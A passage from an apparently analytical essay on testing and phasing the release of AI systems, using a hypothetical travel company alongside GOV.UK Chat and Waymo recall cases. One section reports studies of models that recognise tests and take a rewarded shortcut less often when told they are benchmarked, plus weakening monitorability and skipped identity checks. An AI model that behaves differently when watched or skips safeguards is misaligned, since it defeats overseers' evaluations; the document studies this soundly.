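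Christiano used the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective to train a model on. It leaves out the problem of making sure that the model pursues the objective reliably, even in unfamiliar situations where one bad decision could be disastrous. He did not claim that good conduct at low stakes predicts good conduct at high stakes. If anything, separating the two problems suggests that high-stakes uses need separate evidence.

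Bad conduct at low stakes is more informative than good conduct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a report that makes this argument about AI models. The argument is plausible, but it is an inference, not a measurement. If the refund system skips an identity check during a staff trial, the company has found a real fault. But the system might perform a hundred checks correctly only because no employee gave it an excuse to skip one. Its behavior could also change with the stakes, as frontier models' behavior did in Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles.

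### Models that suspect a test

Another difficulty is that a model may recognize that it is in a trial. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a UK AI Security Institute finding, published in December, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated during 96 percent of its runs in one pre-release test. This doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result, or that it would be as suspicious during ordinary office work.

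There is some evidence that such suspicions affect what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by the blogger cheema, examines Anthropic's own audit of the same model. In 43 percent of transcripts, the auditors' tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

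In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report a study at OpenAI that compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, though one might expect models to behave better there. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted performance significantly, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong.

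A small experiment on another model gave a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

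The two results conflict less than they seem to, because peralice's added line disclosed the test and also hinted at what it measured. The results also come from different models and tasks, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Together they suggest that test results can be too good or too bad, depending on the model and on what it infers the testers want.

Whether the system knows it is being tested probably has little effect on honest mistakes, such as reading June 12 as July 12, but it could have more effect on shortcuts, such as skipping an identity check to finish sooner. Monitoring may not settle whether it does, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

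The travel company can make its internal stage more like real use by giving the system real requests and keeping words like "test" and "trial" out of prompts and account names. It can then compare how often the system skips identity checks on the same kinds of request in shadow running and under limited permissions. If the rate rises once refunds take effect, the shadow results were too favorable. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent, the company would need to check about 770 cases in each arrangement. At 20 live refunds a day, the live cases would take a little under six weeks to collect.

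## Decide when to open the system to customers

Suppose the travel company's employees have used the refund system for their own trips, and an expert has found nearly all of its decisions correct. The company now has to decide how many correct decisions are enough, and how far the results for employees' refunds apply to customers' refunds.

### How many error-free cases are enough

By Chow's rule, the system should handle a case without review only if its chance of being wrong is below *c*/*w*, the review cost divided by the error cost. The same ratio is the highest error rate the company can tolerate in unreviewed cases. At the illustrative prices, the ratio is 10 percent for refunds, 4 percent for bookings and 0.5 percent for legal terms.

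A system with an error rate of exactly *c*/*w* gets one case right with probability 1 − *c*/*w*, and *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *c*/*w*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the company needs enough cases that such a system would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through them without an error:

(1 − *c*/*w*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *c*/*w*)

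For refunds, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the company needs 29 cases. When the tolerable rate is small, *n* is close to 3*w*/*c*, so doubling the cost of an error roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

If the company is willing to accept an error or two, it needs a longer test.

| Task | Tolerable error rate | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
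| Issuing a refund | 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Making a booking | 4% | 74 | 117 | 156 |
| Agreeing a legal term | 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |

The company has to choose a column before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to stop at 29 refunds if there are no errors, and otherwise to continue to 46 and allow one error. A system that gets 10 percent of refunds wrong then has a 7 percent chance of passing, instead of 5 percent. If somebody makes a trivial change after each failure and tests another 29 refunds, up to ten tests in all, the same system has a 38 percent chance of passing.

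Short tests also reject good systems. A system that gets 1 percent of bookings wrong has a 48 percent chance of getting 74 right in a row. If the company tests 156 bookings and allows two errors, the chance of passing rises to 79 percent. At $4 a booking, grading the longer test costs $328 more, which is little compared with the savings from a system that works.

### Related cases and new versions

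These numbers assume that cases are independent, which they may not be. On May 18, 2026, seven driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco, according to Waymo's filing with the American road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Because the cars made the same mistake on the same day, these events are closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

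Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If cases come in groups of *m* and the correlation between errors within a group is *ρ*, each group counts as about *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases. With ten bookings per fare rule and a correlation of 0.5, a group counts as about 1.8 independent bookings, so the company would need about 400 bookings instead of 74.

A new version of the system can invalidate evidence from the old one. Waymo's cars had long used software to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says this behavior appeared only with that release and reports twelve related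 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining a year later whether the fix had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation was finished. This alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the fixed software had been running for almost twelve. But it does show that a repair needs as much testing as the original system.

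One team in *Measuring Agents in Production* keeps old models running alongside new ones because newer models can break agents that worked before. The travel company should therefore restart its count with every new model. It can save time by running the new version on requests that an expert has already graded, provided nobody used those requests to tune it.

### The same model can do worse with customers

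Suppose the system gets 30 percent of unusual refund requests wrong, such as claims after a death in the family, and 2 percent of routine ones. If 10 percent of employees' requests are unusual, the error rate among employees is 4.8 percent (10 percent × 30 percent + 90 percent × 2 percent). If 40 percent of customers' requests are unusual, the error rate among customers is 13.2 percent, although the model hasn't changed.

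At the illustrative $40 per error, the average loss rises from $1.92 to $5.28 per refund, which is more than the $4 a review costs. Testing another thousand staff requests wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only measure the 4.8 percent error rate more precisely.

The shift does less damage if the system's confidence scores identify the unusual requests. Employees then handle those requests, and the error rate among the rest stays at 2 percent. But the system sends employees 400 of every 1,000 requests instead of 100, so the company needs four times as many reviewer hours.

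Customers also phrase ordinary requests in ways that staff may not. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

Error rates can rise even when a tool stays inside an organization. Britain's Home Office uses a language model to summarize asylum interviews for its caseworkers. In its pilot, 9 percent of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that spot checks after the full rollout in April 2026 found higher error rates. The comparison may be unreliable, because the group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and Home Office experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced from April to July.

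### Reweight the staff results

If the company knows how customers' requests differ from employees', it can correct for the difference before any customer uses the system. It weights each graded case by that type of request's share among customers divided by its share among employees. An unusual request gets a weight of 4 (40 percent of customers' requests divided by 10 percent of employees'), and a routine one gets two-thirds (60 percent divided by 90 percent).

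Suppose the expert graded 1,000 staff requests and found 30 errors among the 100 unusual ones and 18 among the 900 routine ones. The weighted number of errors is 30 × 4 + 18 × ⅔, or 132, which gives the correct rate of 13.2 percent. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 100 unusual cases. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted cases give an estimate about as precise as 500 unweighted ones would.

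*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2019) applies this idea to conformal prediction and proves that, with the right weights, conformal sets keep their guarantee even when the new cases come from a different mix. The travel company could estimate its weights by sorting a few hundred old customer emails into kinds. But the method assumes that only the mix changes. If customers' unusual requests are harder than employees', the weighted estimate is too low.

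*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2023) drops the assumption that the right weights are known and instead limits how much the guarantee can weaken, based on how different the old and new cases are. For independent cases, the extra error is at most twice the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any event. That distance is 30 points in this example, so a method that should miss the right answer 5 percent of the time might miss it up to 65 percent of the time, a limit too loose to be useful. The bound is more helpful when requests change slowly, because the company can give recent cases more weight.

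Neither method helps with requests that employees never made. If 5 percent of customers ask for refunds on school trips and no employee did, the weight would be 5 percent divided by zero, because there are no graded requests of that kind. A bound could allow for the missing 5 percent, but only by assuming that the system gets all of those requests wrong.

Customers who try to exploit the system are even harder to plan for, because they change their requests to match what works. Suppose one customer discovers that mentioning a doctor's advice always produces a refund and posts this on a travel forum. Within a day, a request that nobody made during the staff trial may be the most common one. The company can ask employees to look for such loopholes before release, but it can't estimate how likely customers are to exploit the ones employees miss, so it needs to limit how much a successful trick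 can cost.

### A release procedure

The company should first open the system to a small group of customers, because their use of it gives the most direct evidence of how customers behave. It might send 5 percent of customers to the system and leave the rest with its employees. The software should choose the group at random, because people who volunteer to try a new system may have simpler requests or more patience. Each customer should stay in the same group, because otherwise someone whom an employee refuses could try again with the system.

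The internal stage's limits of 20 refunds a day and $50 per refund should stay in place at first, so that a trick that spreads overnight costs at most $1,000 a day. These limits leave larger refunds, such as $400, untested, so raising the $50 limit requires a new test.

An expert should grade every decision the system makes in this stage. Labels from the staff trial can't replace this grading, because they record the right decisions for other people's requests.

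The company should write down its stopping rules before it sees any results, when nobody has a launch to defend. For refunds, it could grade the first 100 decisions and apply this rule:

- With four errors or fewer, it lets in more customers.
- With five to nine, it stays at the same size, looks for causes and then grades a fresh 100.
- At the tenth error, it pauses the system.

A system that gets 10 percent of refunds wrong has a 2 percent chance of passing on the first attempt. The chance of reaching the tenth error is about 87 percent for a system that gets 13.2 percent wrong and 2 percent for one that gets 4.8 percent wrong. Some errors, such as paying without an identity check, should pause the system at once because even one shows that a safeguard doesn't work.

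Once the system passes, the company should change one thing at a time. It could raise the share of customers to 20 percent, then raise the limit on payments, then add refunds for group bookings. If it did all three in the same week and errors increased, it wouldn't know which change to reverse. Success with refunds also isn't a reason to let the system handle bookings, which have their own tolerable error rate and fail in their own ways.

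### Phased release within a loss budget

A company can calculate the share of users for each stage from the amount it is willing to lose, rather than picking shares such as 5 and 20 percent by feel. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) propose an algorithm for this in *Balancing Risk and Reward*. The company sets a budget for the whole experiment. Before each stage, the algorithm combines earlier beliefs with the results so far, then releases the new version to as many users as it can while keeping a low chance of using up the remaining budget.

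A simplified example shows how the stages grow or shrink. Suppose the travel company's budget for wrong refunds is $1,000, enough for 25 at $40 each, and it accepts a 5 percent chance of exceeding that budget. From the staff trial, it estimates an 80 percent chance that the error rate among customers is 5 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 15 percent (illustrative figures). It can then start with about 150 refunds. With more, the risk of exceeding the budget would be above 5 percent, almost entirely because the error rate might be 15 percent.

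If the first 150 refunds contain 8 errors, the company has spent $320, and the higher error rate is now very unlikely. The remaining $680 covers 17 errors, so the next stage can include about 230 refunds. If the first stage had contained 20 errors, the company would have $200 left and good reason to believe the higher rate is correct, so it could release only 18 more refunds.

At that point it should stop instead, because errors at a 15 percent rate cost an average of $6 per refund, while a review costs $4. A loss budget limits how much the company can lose while testing the system, but the company needs a separate rule for deciding whether the system is good enough.

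The calculation also depends on the company's initial beliefs. If it had ruled out an error rate of 15 percent, it would have started with far too many refunds. My example also treats errors as independent, but one misread fare rule could cause many errors at once and use up the budget in an afternoon. And the company can subtract only the losses it knows about, so the method works poorly for contract clauses that cause losses years later. A daily limit in the payment software protects against the first two problems because it applies whatever the company believes.

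### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's chatbot for questions about tax, benefits and other public services reached customers slowly. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, began building it in 2023 and launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026.

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the first five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks. Three were internal and included an exercise in which colleagues from across government tried to break the system. The agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two larger public pilots, and its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) covers the launch.

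| Stage | Users | What the service measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal phases, 2023 | Staff and colleagues | Experts' ratings of answers and sources | The best components, and some ways to misuse the system |
| First outside tests, 2023 | A dozen people, then 1,000 invited | Surveys, and experts' ratings of a sample of answers | Too many inaccurate answers, some inventions, and misplaced trust |
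| Web pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 | 1,084 graded answers, timed tasks, diaries and surveys | Questions phrased in ways the system could not answer with confidence |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | Answers to 1,338 questions, and reactions to speed | A wish for faster answers |
| Launch without publicity, March 2026 | More than 7,800 in seven weeks | Live monitoring | The same performance as in the pilot |

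In the first outside tests, the system invented information mostly when users asked ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Colleagues who know they are testing a prototype are unlikely to make that mistake.

The Government Digital Service decided that the chatbot's answers weren't accurate enough for a government site, although nearly 70 percent of the users surveyed found them useful. That might have been enough for a commercial launch. Government Digital Service (2024) describes further changes and a pilot with people who use GOV.UK to run a business. After the web pilot, the chatbot also began asking users to clarify ambiguous questions.

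The service set limits for each stage in advance. According to an official record published in October 2025 by DSIT, the British science and technology department, the app pilot was limited to 2,000 users and four weeks. Users would then lose access. The chatbot could not make decisions or take actions for anyone.

Across the two public pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate answers, about one for every 52 questions. The service says its safeguards stopped them all. Experts and automated tools rated 90 percent of the answers accurate, up from 76 percent at first. The standard is strict, and many of the answers that failed were only incomplete. But if that rate held after the launch, as many as 1,500 of the first 15,000 answers may have had some fault. These figures come from the operator, and they count errors without regard to how much harm each could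 do, so a wrong answer about the date of a bank holiday counts as much as one about a tax deadline.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that the team doesn't fix individual answers, because the site covers too many topics. Each change must improve at least one of six qualities, such as accuracy or completeness, without making the others worse. The travel company could use the same rule for refunds, so that a fix for overpayments doesn't lead to more wrong refusals.

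### Waymo's employee-first rides

For years, Waymo has opened new cities to its own employees first. In downtown Phoenix, it planned to start with employees as passengers and a specialist behind the wheel, then admit selected members of the public (Waymo, 2022). Employees now start in cars with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo announced these rides in July 2026 for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In September, it announced access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa for a growing number of the people who had signed up (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026).

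The stages in Dallas took longer. Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Robotaxis To Go Fully Autonomous in Dallas in ‘Coming Weeks’* reported in late 2025 that only employees would ride at first. Waymo began admitting people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone that August, after nearly 150,000 people from the list had ridden.

According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its cars' driving in each city with an established baseline, looks for local differences, adjusts the software, and tests it again on roads and in simulation. Waymo's July and September announcements don't include the number of employee rides, the problems on those rides, or the results it requires before opening a city to the public.

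Employee rides can reveal a confusing app or a bad pickup point while inconveniencing only Waymo's staff. But pedestrians and other drivers are exposed to the most serious errors from the first trip, so limiting rides to employees does not confine the harm from those errors to staff.

The problems in Waymo's recall filings also had little to do with who was riding. On April 20, 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road, detected the water and slowed down but didn't stop. That day, Waymo barred its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of such floods, as it explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It did so long before it had a permanent fix.

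The freeway problem was harder to contain. Six cars had driven past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on two days in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restrictions. After the case of the seven cars near San Francisco in May, it stopped freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25. In November, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways after three more entered a closure south of San Francisco (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt there. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two further recalls covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

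Each time Waymo resumed freeway service, it had made a fix that didn't cover the next case. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls for monitoring after release to check whether the cars perform as well as Waymo assumed when it approved them. Waymo did find problems this way, including the first school bus incident. But any one trip is unlikely to encounter a construction closure, so a few weeks without an incident are weak evidence that a fix works.

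Waymo says its cars are in 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The recalls are consistent with this, because a system can be safer than people on average and still have a fault that needs fixing.

When they opened their systems to outside users, the Government Digital Service met new kinds of questions and users who trusted the answers too much, while Waymo met rare road conditions that more driving of any kind would eventually have revealed. Neither has published internal error rates that outsiders could compare with the later ones, so we can't tell from these cases how well internal results predict external ones.

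### Who pays for the learning

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from their use *iterative deployment*. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it argued that no amount of laboratory testing can predict every way people will use or abuse a system. A company that waits until it understands everything will also release a more powerful system to people with no practice using weaker ones.

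GOV.UK Chat supports the first part of this argument. Misplaced trust in its answers appeared only once outsiders used the system, and it was better to discover this with about a thousand users than with millions.

The objection is that the system's errors harm outsiders, while the company and later customers get most of the benefit from what is learned. Suppose the travel company sends 5 percent of its 1,000 monthly refund requests to a system that gets 13.2 percent wrong, or about seven of the 50. If a quarter of those errors are wrong refusals, as in the earlier figures, one or two customers a month lose money they were owed so that the company can learn the system's error rate.

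For refunds, the company can largely meet this objection. It can tell customers that software is deciding, let them choose an employee instead, and correct every wrong refusal the expert finds without waiting for a complaint. Correcting two wrong refusals a month, at $70 each, costs $140. Customers still lose some time, but the company now covers most of the cost of the errors it learns from.

The same answer doesn't work for a child crossing in front of a school bus. The child didn't agree to take part, and money can't undo the injury. So early outside use is easiest to justify when the harm is limited, the company can repair it, and the people exposed have a real choice about taking part. If any of these conditions is missing, the company needs more evidence from simulations, shadow running or supervised use before outside use begins.

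The argument for learning also depends on having an expert grade the decisions. A company that only waited for complaints would expose customers to the same risk and learn much less.

### The four tasks at the gates

The system can keep drafting adverts for the copywriter, since errors in drafts cost little and the copywriter will read them anyway. If a false promise to the public costs $500, publishing without a copywriter requires an error rate of at most 0.8 percent. To show that, the company needs 373 drafts in a row without an error. The 200 or so drafts from the past three months probably contained about ten errors.

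Refunds are the best candidate for release. The company should first run the system in shadow mode on real requests, which tests it on the right mix of cases without putting customers at risk. If the system passes the unusual requests to employees and gets 2 percent of the rest wrong, it has a 95 percent chance of making four errors or fewer in 100 decisions. The company can then let it decide refunds of up to $50 for 5 percent of customers. With two in five requests going to employees, the system will decide about 30 a month, so a test of 100 live decisions will take more than three months. The daily limit on payments stays the same however many customers are included, so the company could instead start with 20 percent of them and finish in under a month.

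The copywriters' three months count for almost nothing in this decision, because they involved a different task and different requests.

Bookings should follow later, beginning with those that customers can cancel for free. The company can grade each one before the cancellation period ends and repair most errors cheaply. It should plan for 156 bookings, spread over many fare rules and airlines, with at most two errors. Nonrefundable bookings need a separate gate. If an error in one of these costs $400, the tolerable error rate falls to 1 percent, and the company needs 299 bookings without an error.

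Legal terms don't qualify for opening to customers, because handling 598 contracts would take thirty years and no model will stay in service that long. The company could pay the lawyer to grade the system's answers on 598 old or invented contracts, but this would cost $59,800 to save at most $2,000 a year in fees, and the next model would need a new test. The system can draft clauses and flag suspicious ones, while the lawyer reviews every contract and a person signs it.
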